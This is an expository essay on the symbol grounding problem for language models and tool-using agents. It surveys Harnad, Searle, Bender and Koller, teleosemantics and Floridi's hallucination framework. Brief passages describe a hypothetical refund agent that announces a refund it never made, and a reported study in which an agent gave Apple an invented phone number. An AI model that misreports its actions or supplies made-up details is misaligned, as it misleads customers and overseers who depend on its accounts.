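# Grounding in AI systems: tying language-model outputs to real-world consequences

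## What it means for a symbol to be grounded

Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to something other than more symbols. Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word for a problem about meaning, such as what makes the name "Paris" refer to a city when the letters alone do not. Large language models have given the problem a practical side. They learn mostly from text and produce text, but companies now let them send that text to software that pays out money, changes files or moves a robot arm. When a model produces the word "refund", one can ask both what the word refers to and what happens in the world because the model produced it.

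### How a model's text becomes an action

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words such as "-ing", and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pre-training, software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that did come next more probable in that context. After training on at least hundreds of billions of words, the model has similar vectors for tokens that appear in similar contexts, and it can continue almost any text plausibly.

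A language model that only continues text plausibly makes an awkward product, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, they give it instructions paired with good responses. In preference tuning, people compare two responses and mark the better one by standards such as helpfulness or factual accuracy. The best-known version of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses those comparisons to train a second model that gives each response a score, called the reward. The method then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score higher, without letting it drift far from its earlier behaviour.

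The model still only produces text, and a tool call turns that text into an action. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the steps. The developer of an application supplies a list of tools, each with a name and a schema that describes the inputs it accepts. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured block, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes as containing an identifier for the call, the name of the tool and an input that fits the schema. Ordinary code in the application reads the block, runs the operation and puts the result back into the conversation, and the model continues from there. An agent is a language model run in this loop until it produces a final answer.

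Anthropic writes, "The model can describe these actions, but only a tool can perform them." The model receives the tool's schema and whatever the tool's code returns, which is usually more text, but never the code itself.

### The Chinese dictionary

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read them. The worry about symbols that lead only to more symbols is older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) was writing about symbolic AI, whose programs combine arbitrary tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes. A person can read such tokens as standing for blocks, patients or chess pieces, and Harnad asked whether that reading belongs to the program at all. He thought the tokens were like the words in a book, which have meaning because readers bring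 meanings to them, and he called the tokens' meaning "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads.

Harnad took one illustration from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself answering questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters, without knowing what any of them meant. In Harnad's own example, someone has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of unknown characters, finds another, looks that up, and so on, around what Harnad called a merry-go-round. He considered this difficult but not hopeless. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar, but they start with a language of their own, experience of the world, and reasonable guesses about what an ancient people would have written down.

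In the harder version of Harnad's example, the learner has no first language and must acquire Chinese from a dictionary alone. Harnad thought this was impossible, and that this version resembled the task facing a purely symbolic program. He added in a note that the learner would do no better with the entire body of Chinese literature instead of the dictionary. That note matters more for language models than the example does, since their training data is much more like a literature than a dictionary. Whether that much text can suffice is still in dispute.

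Harnad proposed grounding a basic set of words in perception and defining other words in terms of them. For example, if "zebra" is defined as "horse" with "stripes", a person who can already recognise horses and stripes by sight could use that definition to recognise a zebra on first seeing one, because the new word inherits its grounding from the old ones. Two kinds of internal representation connect the basic words to perception. "Iconic representations" are copies of the shapes that objects project onto the sense organs, and they allow a system to tell two horses apart. "Categorical representations" keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, and they allow the system to name a horse as a horse. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn those features from examples, given feedback about the right names.

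He also wrote that, strictly, the problem concerns only people who want to model the mind. Someone whose machine does everything they want with ungrounded symbols has no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. He suspected, though, that grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

### Five relations with one name

Language models transform vectors by learned arithmetic and follow no explicit rules about symbols, so they do not fit Harnad's description of a symbol system. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argued that the grounding problem still applies to these models, because it is unclear why the vectors of a network trained only on text should be about dogs or uranium. To answer this, the two authors first had to distinguish five relations that different research communities had called "grounding".

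Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world it is about. The word "Paris" and a street map of Paris both have this grounding.

Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to records of perception and movement inside the same system. For a person, "football" calls up the motion of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of a boot on the ball. Harnad's icons and feature detectors ground symbols in this way.

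Relational grounding connects words to other words. Anyone who accepts that bachelors are unmarried males has connected "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male". Language models plausibly have a lot of relational grounding, because their vectors are based on which words occur together.

In communicative grounding, two speakers work together until they both understand their words the same way. For example, one speaker who mishears a phrase might ask the other to repeat it.

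Epistemic grounding connects language to a store of information. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program, searched a store of rules and facts about blood infections and suggested a diagnosis that matched the patient's symptoms.

Coelho Mollo and Millière then discard every sense except the referential one as an answer to Harnad, because the others only link representations to other representations and so leave the circularity in place. MYCIN's rules were about bacteria, but nothing in the rule base explains what made them about bacteria. Similarly, linking a word to a stored image of a football doesn't explain what makes the image about a football. If the explanation is that the image resembles a football, then the resemblance provides the grounding, not the link between word and image. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a small exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the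 inferences they license. Even Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, a reply whose subtitle calls the problem unsolved, accepts that reference is the relation at issue. "Grounding" without an adjective therefore means referential grounding.

Software engineers mostly use "grounding" to mean connecting a model's output to verifiable sources of information, which is how Google's *Grounding API*, a reference page for developers, defines it. The developer switches on Google Search, Google Maps or a collection of the company's own documents, and the model's answer draws on what the search retrieves. Google lists fewer invented facts among the benefits of this epistemic grounding, along with links that let a reader check the answer. One sample question on the page asks when the next total solar eclipse will occur in the United States. Search can tie the answer to a public web page,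 but the page's connection to the eclipse itself depends on astronomers' work, which the search feature doesn't check. With Maps, the source can be a customer's review. If the restaurant has changed hands since the review was written, an answer can be grounded in Google's sense and still be wrong about the food.

### From "your refund has been issued" to money in an account

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer service. A customer has returned a jacket and wants the $40 back, and the agent writes, "Your refund has been issued." For the customer to get the money, the agent must also make a tool call, the call must create a database record, the record must lead to a bank transfer, and the transfer must reach the customer's account. Each step can succeed while the next one fails.

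The first gap is between the sentence and the tool call. After a polite exchange about a returned jacket, a model is very likely to write "your refund has been issued", whether or not it has output a call to the refund tool. If it writes only the sentence, no code runs.

Even if the model outputs the call, the application may fail to execute it or the tool may return an error, and then no record of a refund exists. A call can also run without error and create the wrong record. For example, Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, requires the amount of a partial refund to be a whole number in the currency's smallest unit, so $40 is 4000 (*Refund and cancel payments*). An agent that enters 40 has made a valid request for forty cents. Stripe rejects refunds that exceed the original charge, so it would catch an amount that is too large if the jacket was all the customer bought.

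Even when the record is correct, the money may not move. Stripe pays refunds from the shop's available balance. If that balance is too low, a card refund stays pending until the shop adds funds, while refunds to other payment methods fail. The shop's own order database can also be wrong, because a program can mark an order as refunded before sending a request to the payment company, or without sending one.

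An agent that looks up a refund's status may not learn whether the customer has received the money. According to Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses*, "Refunded" means that Stripe has successfully initiated the refund, but doesn't guarantee that it has arrived. For some payment methods, Stripe must first ask the customer for bank details, and it marks the refund "succeeded" when it expects the money to arrive, so an agent that accurately reports this status is passing on a forecast. If the customer's bank then returns the money, perhaps because of a typo in the account number, the status changes to "requires_action".

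In the last step, the refund reaches the customer's account. Stripe tells shops that this usually takes about 5 to 10 business days from the request. If the account is closed or there is a problem with the card, the bank may return the money to Stripe, which puts it back in the shop's balance. That can take up to 30 days, and the shop then has to find another way to refund the customer. The call, the record and the transfer may therefore all have been in order when the agent wrote its sentence, even if the customer still doesn't have the money a month later.

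A customer's bank statement can also differ from the reported refund without the customer losing money. When a shop refunds a payment soon after the charge, the original charge may disappear from the statement and no credit will appear. A customer who looks for a credit will think the agent was wrong, even though all the money has been returned. With bank debits, a customer who disputes the charge with the bank while the shop is issuing its own refund can receive the money twice. Checking for "a credit of $40" would give the wrong result in both cases.

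Part of the problem is that "issued" is ambiguous. A payment company may count a refund as issued once it has sent the request, whereas a customer is likely to think the money has arrived or nearly arrived. This is a failure of communicative grounding, and better bookkeeping would not fix it. Reference is a separate question, because a sentence can be about a refund that never took place, which is why it is false rather than meaningless. It is also unclear which part of an agent would do the referring. Coelho Mollo and Millière revisited their paper in 2026 and left open whether the bearer of meaning in such systems is the base model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, or the tool-using loop over time.

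Three proposals for tying a model's outputs to the world each try to secure a different link. Embodiment targets the link between a representation and the physical thing it is about. It gives the model sensors and motors so that it can perceive outcomes instead of reading reports of them, though a camera is little help with something like a bank balance. Training on the results of actions targets the link between the model's output and the eventual outcome. It turns some measure of success into a reward, so that a refund that arrives scores better than one the agent merely announces. Restricted or formally verified tools target the link between a tool call and the record it leaves. They allow the model to act only through calls that trusted code checks against written rules, and the strictest versions add a mathematical proof about the checking.

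## Arguments over whether a system trained on text can refer to things

Giving a model a body, rewarding it for results and checking its tool calls would each add a link to the world that training on text may not supply. Whether a model's words refer to anything without these additions is an older question, and philosophers have argued about it mostly through thought experiments. They largely agree about how the models work but disagree about what a system needs for its words to refer to anything.

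### The Chinese room and the robot

The scene that Harnad borrowed from John Searle, known as the Chinese room, comes from an argument about understanding that Searle published in 1980:

1. A computer program handles symbols only by their shapes.
2. Searle, who knows no Chinese, could follow such a program by hand and produce answers that a Chinese speaker would accept.
3. He would still not understand any Chinese.
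4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that Searle lacks.

Running the program is therefore not enough to understand Chinese, however good the answers are. The same reasoning casts doubt on whether the program can refer to things, because nothing in the room links a character to the thing it stands for.

Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the understanding belongs to him, the rule books and the paper together. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand nothing. Other critics proposed putting the room inside a robot, where sensors would supply the input and the output would drive motors. Searle thought this changed nothing, because a camera's signals would reach him as more marks he could not read. According to *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (Gubelmann, 2024), philosophers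 generally agree that the robot does not solve the problem.

Harnad disagrees in *Language writ large* (2025), a published dialogue with ChatGPT. A program is the same program on any hardware, including a man with a rule book, so Searle can take the computer's place and report that he understands nothing. But sensing and moving can't be done just by following rules about symbols. A camera, for example, has to turn light into electrical signals. If Searle does the robot's computing, he does only part of what the robot does, so we can't infer anything about the whole robot from his failure to understand. This is the reply about components again, except that Searle can no longer answer it by memorising everything. The Chinese room argument therefore can't rule out that a robot would understand Chinese, though this doesn't show that one would.

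### An octopus on the telegraph line

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the worry to language models in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. Bender and Koller's argument runs as follows:

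1. Meaning connects linguistic form, such as print or telegraph signals, to something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. The octopus receives only form, and so does a model trained on text.
3. Nobody can work out the connection from form alone.

So neither the octopus nor the model can learn what words mean. Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would be exposed if a bear attacked one islander, who begged for advice on fighting it off with sticks. The octopus would be unable to give useful advice, because it had never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

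That prediction has held up poorly. Gubelmann adds two more islanders, who have become experts at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. An octopus that listened to them for long enough could give excellent advice without ever encountering a stick. Most people, by contrast, would be no help against a bear, yet nobody concludes that they don't understand English. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers about how to build a coconut catapult, another question Bender and Koller thought the octopus couldn't answer. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the story, the islanders may never notice the switch. The example then rests only on the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing until a person reads them.

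Other philosophers reject the claim that text is mere form. Externalists about reference hold that what a word refers to depends partly on its history outside the speaker's head. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes two externalist replies. Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's inputs are words with histories of use, and Koch argued in 2025 that a model's use of a name can inherit the name's reference from the training data. A student who has only read about Napoleon refers to him in the same way, through a chain of earlier speakers. On this view, the octopus could refer to coconuts because the islanders used the word to refer to them.

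The weak point of this argument is how a new user of a name joins the chain. Saul Kripke, whose account Koch builds on, required someone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. A parrot that repeats "Napoleon" doesn't meet that requirement. Whether a language model has anything that could count as such an intention is about as controversial as whether it refers.

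### Harnad's thousand words

Harnad thinks language models lack an ability that no history of their words could supply. He distinguishes two versions of the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. To pass T2, the text-only version, a machine must match what people can do with words. To pass T3, the robotic version, it must also match what people can do with the things those words name. Harnad classes language models as T2 systems and holds that grounding requires T3 abilities.

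Harnad's argument depends on two ways of learning what a word refers to. In direct grounding, a learner tries to do the right thing with a kind of object, such as eating the edible mushrooms and leaving the others, and gradually learns from the consequences which features distinguish one kind from the other. In indirect grounding, a learner picks up a word from a description, such as "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". This has to start from words the learner grounded directly. A language model has grounded no words directly, so Harnad concludes that it can't ground any indirectly either.

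A learner doesn't have to ground every word directly, because some words can be learned from definitions. Imagine a dictionary with four entries: "big" means not small, "small" means not big, "huge" means very big, and "tiny" means very small. Someone who knows only what "big" refers to, and can follow "not" and "very", can work out the other three. Starting with "small" would work equally well. Harnad and his colleagues looked for the smallest sets of starting words in real dictionaries, treating each dictionary as a network of words that define other words. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a short paper from December 2025, Harnad puts the smallest set at as few as 1,000 words, among those that children learn earliest.

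Only the learner of a definition needs grounding, not its source. A person can learn what "zebra" refers to from a dictionary, even though the dictionary has no contact with the world, and Harnad says a person can learn from a language model in the same way. This explains how a system could give useful answers even if its words refer to nothing for the system itself.

The best reply depends on why direct grounding works. Coelho Mollo and Millière objected that Harnad's original proposal, which links a word to a sensory record, only links one representation to another. If so, the word must be grounded by the consequences that correct the learner. This correction is a kind of selection, since it keeps the habits that succeed and weakens the ones that fail. Harnad insists that the learner must act on the things themselves, while Coelho Mollo and Millière think that other kinds of selection can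 also ground a word.

### Reference through selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on teleosemantics, a family of theories in which an internal state is about whatever it was selected to carry information about. They set two conditions for referential grounding. First, the state must have a causal link to the thing it refers to that carries information, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Second, because every effect carries some information about its cause, the system must also use the state for the information it carries.

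The other condition is that the state must have acquired the function of carrying that information, through evolution or learning. Without a function, the state could not misrepresent anything. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping explains why animals still have hearts, and a heart that stops pumping fails to perform that function. Certain neurons in the visual cortex likewise have the function of detecting edges. In the Kanizsa illusion, where people see the outline of a triangle that hasn't been drawn, these neurons respond to edges that aren't there and so misrepresent what is on the page.

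Language models meet the causal condition fairly easily. People's dealings with the world shape the text they write, and that text shapes the model during training. The link is indirect, but most people also have only an indirect link to enriched uranium, and they can still talk about it.

The harder question is whether any of a model's states have the function of tracking the world, since pre-training rewards only the prediction of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument appeals to preference tuning:

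1. A state's function is the effect that explains why selection kept the state.
2. Preference tuning keeps states because they help the model to give factually accurate answers.
3. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world as well as the text.

Some states of a tuned model therefore have the function of tracking the world, and the answers they help produce refer to it. In the paper's simplified example, judges rank answers solely by factual accuracy. A model tuned on those rankings may still invent facts. These inventions count as errors because the states have failed to do the job that training selected them for.

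Grindrod objected in 2024 that pre-training produces most of a model's abilities, so it would be odd if a comparatively marginal procedure determined whether its outputs have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate matters, since very simple organisms can have states that are about things and a very capable system might have none.

They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Training then favours network states that track the situation. They claim this only for limited domains, such as records of board games, where experimenters have found such states.

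If these conditions are right, a system doesn't need a body to refer to things, since a model trained on text and tuned for accuracy can meet both conditions. Having a body isn't enough either, because it can leave the model's history of selection unchanged. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out, but nobody trained the language model further on whether the steps succeeded. On this account, its words refer to exactly what they did before it had a robot. Images can fail to help for a similar reason. Training rewards CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, only for correct matches. However, Coelho Mollo and Millière think training a model on successful robot movements plausibly gives its states new functions.

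Their theory has a consequence that many people find hard to accept. Suppose a new model's random parameters happen to match a trained model's exactly. The two models would respond identically to every prompt, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the new model's states refer to nothing because no process selected them, although a little further training would begin to change that. Neither talking to the models nor inspecting their parameters could show which one refers.

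### Whose contact with the world?

Cojocariu agrees that training selects internal states, but contrasts this with natural selection. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, so frogs with reliable detectors leave more offspring. This selection happens in the world where the flies are, and its standard of success comes from the frog's own need to eat. Training selects a language model's states on text, by a standard that comes from people. A human rater compares an answer with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the raters have contact with the world and the model has it only through them.

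The argument from preference tuning has a gap. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank answers by truth, but real judges can rank only by what they believe to be true. When a belief is false, training favours the answer that matches it. One could therefore say that the selected states have the function of tracking the judges' approval. Coelho Mollo and Millière think general worries about exactly what a state represents are misguided, but here the choice has practical consequences, because a model selected to satisfy judges and a model selected to be right will give different answers wherever the judges are mistaken. A reward based on the outcome itself, such as whether the refund arrived, would avoid this problem.

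Borrowing a standard from someone else can't by itself rule out reference, though. Shepherds have bred sheepdogs by their own judgement of good herding, and a sheepdog's eyes still track sheep. Cojocariu's case therefore depends mostly on the fact that the model, unlike the sheepdog, receives only text. The frog's detector stops firing when a fly leaves, but nothing in a trained model changes when a fire goes out.

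Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take a language model to Mars. The meanings of their words change with their circumstances, and "outside" soon means a lethal near-vacuum. The model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air, and will keep doing so until someone trains it on text the settlers have written. This shows that the model is out of date, but it's less clear that it shows a failure of reference, because a settler who had landed that morning could make the same mistake while clearly referring to the outdoors.

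The settlers could also connect the model to a pressure gauge, so that its input changed whenever the pressure outside did. Cojocariu would not accept this as grounding. He thinks grounding develops when an organism has a series of encounters with the world, from one place in it, and cares how they turn out. In his view, adding a camera or a better data feed to a system trained on huge batches of data would not give it that kind of history.

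### Hallucination as a failed inclusion

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, would reject the gauge for a different reason, which they present within a mathematical framework. They start with a set *W* of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might be. A proposition is a subset of *W* that contains exactly the worlds where the proposition is true. They write *h* for the situation of a person with a question, including what that person already knows. Two routes lead from *h* to a set of propositions:

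- On the human route, the person consults reliable content written by people and interprets it. The result is P_human(h), the set of propositions that a well-informed reader could draw from that content.
- On the model route, the person writes a prompt, software turns it into tokens, the model produces a string, and a person interprets the string. The result is P_AI(h).

Both routes end in sets because a question can have several phrasings and a sentence can have several readings. The model's answer is sound when

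P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that every proposition in the answer also belongs to the human set. A hallucination is any proposition that breaks this rule. Floridi and colleagues take the example of Alice, who asks for the main inputs to photosynthesis. Her human set is {light, carbon dioxide, water}.

| Propositions in the model's answer | Included in the human set? | Result |
|---|---|---|
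| {light, carbon dioxide} | Yes | Sound, though incomplete |
| {light, carbon dioxide, soil} | No, because of soil | Hallucination |
| {} (the model declines to answer) | Yes | Sound |

The empty set is a subset of every set, so a model that refused every question would never hallucinate.

Ambiguous prompts need a stricter rule. Suppose two people type "What is the capital of Georgia?", one thinking of the country and the other of the American state. The first person's human set contains only the proposition about Tbilisi, and the second person's contains only the proposition about Atlanta. To be safe whoever is asking, the model may use only propositions in both sets. There are none, so it should decline to answer or ask which Georgia the person means.

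The inclusion test measures agreement with sources, which can differ from truth. A support chatbot at the payments company Klarna correctly answered a question about writing Python code. Floridi and colleagues count the answer as a failure because nothing in Klarna's customer-service material supported it. A false answer can also pass the test. If a shop's database wrongly lists a jacket as refunded, and that database is the content a person would consult, an agent that repeats the entry passes.

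### More content, or contact with the world?

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. In their view, people ground words by perceiving and handling things and by being accountable to other speakers for what they say. A model learns patterns in the resulting texts, which are already meaningful, and produces strings that people can interpret, so all the grounding comes from the people who write the texts and those who read the output. Their diagram has an arrow labelled "experience" from the human situation *h* to the world, but no such arrow on the model's route.

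The mathematics doesn't establish that conclusion. The inclusion test doesn't use the experience arrow, and a model that passed the test on every question would still lack the arrow. The authors left it out of the model's route because they had already concluded, for philosophical reasons, that models don't experience the world.

They apply the same reasoning to everything else that might connect a model to the world. A photograph is a representation that people made with a device. A robot's camera produces digital data, in which the robot's network finds statistical patterns. They call the results of a web search, a database query or a run of code "still content". These results enter the diagram where written text does, and taking more ungrounded steps never produces grounding. By this standard, a reading from the gauge on Mars is also content.

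But human senses also deliver signals, so if processing signals disqualifies a robot from referring to things, it seems to disqualify a brain as well. Cells in the retina convert light into electrical pulses, and the visual cortex works with those pulses. The edge-detecting neurons that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe are connected to edges only through a long causal chain.

Floridi and colleagues draw a sharp line between human contact with the world and the data robots collect, but none of the differences they offer obviously supports it. They say that images are human creations, which is true of the photographs in a training set but not of readings from an unattended gauge. They say that human contact with the world is richer, which is a difference of degree. They also say that people have experiences and take responsibility for their claims. Those differences may well matter, but then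 the objection is that robots lack experience or responsibility, and calling their data "content" adds nothing to it. Floridi and colleagues themselves describe it as contentious whether sufficiently sophisticated sensing and movement could ground symbols in future.

The diagram also has no arrow for actions. It represents a tool as something to consult, which suits a search engine but leaves out a tool that issues refunds. When an agent issues a refund, its output changes *W*, and the result it gets back depends partly on what it did. The framework therefore doesn't distinguish reading a database from changing one, although an agent's ability to change *W* doesn't prove that the word "refund" refers to anything for the agent.

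In his December 2025 response to Floridi and colleagues, Harnad agrees that language models have no grounding and that they learn from text about the world instead of from the world. But he calls the experience arrow "a pale abstraction" of what grounding requires, because a system must be able to act on the things its words refer to as well as receive input from them. He also thinks "circumventing" is too kind a word, and says the models cheat on the Turing test with "a superhuman database of crib notes". The two sides also disagree about whether a body would help. Harnad thinks that a robot with human abilities would have grounded words, and his test for a machine is whether it has learned enough categories through its own trial and error. Floridi and colleagues doubt that a robot can ground anything as long as it processes representations.

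### Rejecting the question, or redefining reference

Gubelmann argues that the grounding problem doesn't apply to language models. He thinks it arises only if we assume either that a mind works with inner symbols (a "language of thought") whose link to the world needs explaining, or that words get their meaning by corresponding to things. He finds no reason to attribute inner symbols to a neural network, and he prefers a pragmatic theory of meaning, in which words get their meaning from a community's norms for using them correctly. Those norms leave patterns in what people write, which a model can learn.

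Gubelmann's case against inner symbols relied partly on how poorly the models of 2024 handled systematic inference. Models have improved a great deal since, and he allowed that new evidence could reopen the question. Floridi and colleagues object to the other half of his argument. They distinguish taking part in a practice from being a tool that others use in one. Someone who makes a claim can be asked for reasons and held responsible, whereas training a model on feedback only adjusts its parameters.

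Another difficulty is that many norms of use depend on facts about the world. It is correct to tell a customer "your refund has been issued" only if someone has issued the refund. A model can learn from text that speakers follow this norm, but text alone won't show whether someone has issued the refund for a particular jacket. The pragmatic theory may explain what the sentence means, but the model still needs some connection to the facts to use it correctly.

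Rhee still asks whether a system trained on text can refer to things, but changes the account of reference. Nobody can observe in another person the hook that philosophers often describe between a word and a thing. People judge that someone is referring to Paris because that person can use the name in different contexts, distinguish the French capital from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and draw sensible conclusions. Rhee calls this pattern a "referential profile". In people it includes perceptions, memories and feelings, and no two people have quite the same one. Communication works because the profiles overlap enough and speakers can correct one another where they don't.

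According to Rhee, human profiles leave traces in text, and training turns those traces into numerical structure. To complete "The Louvre is located in" and to answer a question about Paris, Texas, a model has to activate different parts of what it has learned about the name "Paris". Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference, which is inherited from human practice but quite unlike human reference. On this view, reference is partly a matter of degree, and an examiner can probe it with questions and corrections.

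Harnad, like Floridi and colleagues, says that a model's apparent meaning derives from people, and they take this as a reason to deny that the meaning is the model's own. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw the opposite conclusion from the same causal link to people. They argue that a model comes to refer to uranium through human writers, but once it does, its words refer to uranium whether or not anyone interprets them.

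### What argument can settle

Fluent answers don't show that a model refers to anything, because Harnad expects fluent answers even from a system with no grounding. The lack of a body doesn't by itself limit what a model can write, and the bear example was a poor guide to what models would be able to do.

Philosophers have not settled which theory of reference is correct, and ordinary cases are of limited help. People perceive things, act on them, learn about them from others and are held responsible for what they say, so nobody previously had to decide which of these grounds their words. Language models have some of these features, or something like them, without the others, and intuitions formed on people don't clearly settle whether the models can refer.

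The theories differ in how far evidence could settle the question. Researchers can investigate Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions by experimenting on a model's internal states and examining records of its training. They would need to find out whether a state carries information about a thing, whether the model uses that information, and whether training kept the state for that reason. They could test Harnad's position on a robot that had learned many categories by acting on things. Cojocariu holds that no evaluation conducted in language can distinguish grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. If grounding requires experience, as Floridi and colleagues suggest, it is hard to see what a machine could do to show that it is grounded.

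A theory of reference also cannot establish whether a particular output had its intended effect. An agent may fail to issue a refund even if its word "refund" refers to refunds, and a ten-line script may pay the customer on time without anyone attributing meaning to it.

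## How working in an open world differs from being grounded

A ten-line refund script works because its programmer knew in advance what it would have to handle: an order number, an amount and a reply from the payment company. It has no rule for a customer who returns half of a two-piece suit. An agent built on a language model may well work out what to do, but handling a case that nobody listed is a different property from having words that are about things. The agent's success therefore doesn't show that its word "suit" refers to suits in a way that the script's order number doesn't refer to an order.

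### Two properties, four systems

In robot planning, an open world is one where the closed-world assumption fails. *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023) explains that under this assumption, a planner has complete knowledge of its domain, so it knows every true statement to be true. *RAPid-Learn* (2022), which describes a way for agents to recover from surprises, treats an agent's knowledge as a list of entities, states, predicates (such as "is open") and operators (such as "grasp"). A novelty adds items that are not on the list. The agent can still compute a plan from its old list, but the plan fails when the agent carries it out.

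*NovPhy* (2023), a set of tests of physical reasoning, uses a hierarchy of novelty, taken from an American defence research programme, that includes new objects, relations, goals and events. For a refund agent, half a suit is a new object, and a payment company going offline halfway through a refund is a new event. A system works in an open world to the extent that it completes its tasks despite such novelty.

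An old-fashioned thermostat has almost none of this ability. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes, which switches the heating on or off. The bend carries information about temperature, and because the thermostat uses that information, it has more contact with the world than a dictionary does. But if someone puts a candle under it, the heating goes off in a cold house, and the thermostat has no way to detect that the strip is wrong about the room. Bielecka and Miłkowski argue in *Representationalism and Rationality* that an agent can learn from its mistakes only if it can misrepresent things. The thermostat makes what an engineer would call mistakes, but it doesn't learn from them.

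Suppose a robot sorts forty kinds of kitchenware, and it learned to recognise each kind by trying to pick things up and dropping some of them. Its symbol for "mug" would meet Harnad's requirement that a learner act on the things themselves, at least for that category. It would also satisfy Coelho Mollo and Millière, because learning preserved the symbol's link to mugs for its usefulness. But the robot's grounded symbols only equip it for a closed world. If it is given a gravy boat, which is not one of the forty kinds, it either stops or sorts it as a mug.

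A language-model agent may be able to work in an open world without being fully grounded. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review, which it did with one avoidable human intervention. The agent gave Apple an invented phone number that didn't connect to the developer's phone, and the app still reached the store. This shows that success at an open-ended task doesn't guarantee that every symbol the agent used is tied to what it is supposed to stand for. It doesn't show that the agent's words refer to nothing, since people also invent phone numbers on forms.

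People both work in an open world and are grounded, though not in every word they use. A shop assistant, for example, can process the return of a viscose blouse without knowing what viscose is.

### Meanings that the designer supplied

The thermostat's strip tracks temperature because engineers chose the metals and marked the dial. Whether such a tie counts as the system's own depends on how much help a designer may give. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), Taddeo and Floridi proposed a strict answer, the "zero semantical commitment condition". Under this condition, a solution to the grounding problem may not assume that the system starts with any meanings or let anyone supply them from outside. The system may have sensors, memory and learning algorithms, as long as these do not already contain meanings.

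Taddeo and Floridi tested eight proposals against this condition, and all failed. To test Harnad's, they imagined a robot with a camera and a neural network that has to form the category "quadruped animal". If a trainer labels the pictures, the category comes from the trainer. If the network sorts unlabelled pictures, its designers have still built in biases about which features matter, and someone has to check whether the resulting groups make sense.

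This standard makes more sense as a rule about explanations than as a test of whether a particular system is grounded. An explanation of where meaning first comes from can't rely on someone who already has it. If the standard were a test, language models would fail it because people who already knew what the words meant wrote their training text. But children would fail too. A child whose father points and says "dog" gets help from someone who knows the word, and she sees the dog with a visual system that evolution tuned before she was born.

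Two years later, Taddeo and Floridi, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, offered a proposal of their own, called action-based semantics. Their example is FOTOC, an imaginary robot that moves around a laboratory. It consists of two linked machines, one that acts and one that assigns symbols:

1. FOTOC turns left by 32 degrees. This interaction with its environment, *e*, puts the first machine into an internal state *S* = *f*(*e*).
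2. The second machine reads that state more coarsely, simply as a left turn.
3. It takes an arbitrary unused symbol and stores it with the state. The symbol is therefore *g*(*f*(*e*)), a function of a function of what the robot did.
4. When the second machine next receives a state that it can't tell apart from the stored one, it produces the same symbol.

The symbol means the internal state and, through it, the action. FOTOC's purpose doesn't affect this meaning. If FOTOC turned left by accident, the symbol would still mean turning left. Taddeo and Floridi regard this as an advantage, because a goal would introduce an outside standard of success.

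So far the proposal arguably meets the condition, but it achieves very little. If the symbol appears whenever the state occurs, whatever the robot was trying to do, then the symbol can't be wrong, any more than the bend in the thermostat's strip can. The symbol also names something FOTOC does, and much more would be needed to get a word for laboratories or dogs.

Taddeo and Floridi add learning and evolution. Pairings of state and symbol grow stronger with use, and robots that form stable pairings get more energy from the environment. Robots then start to exchange symbols. A robot that hides when another produces the symbol for hiding is more likely to escape a predator and reproduce, so a shared vocabulary spreads. Taddeo and Floridi describe this as a possible route and did not build the robots.

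In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) replied to Taddeo and Floridi with a dilemma about their robots. If the robots have goals, they are open to the objection Taddeo and Floridi had raised against other people's robots, that they have a built-in standard of success. If the robots have no goals, nothing they do counts as success or failure, and they are like sunflowers turning to the light, which Taddeo and Floridi had used as an example of behaviour that needs no meaning.

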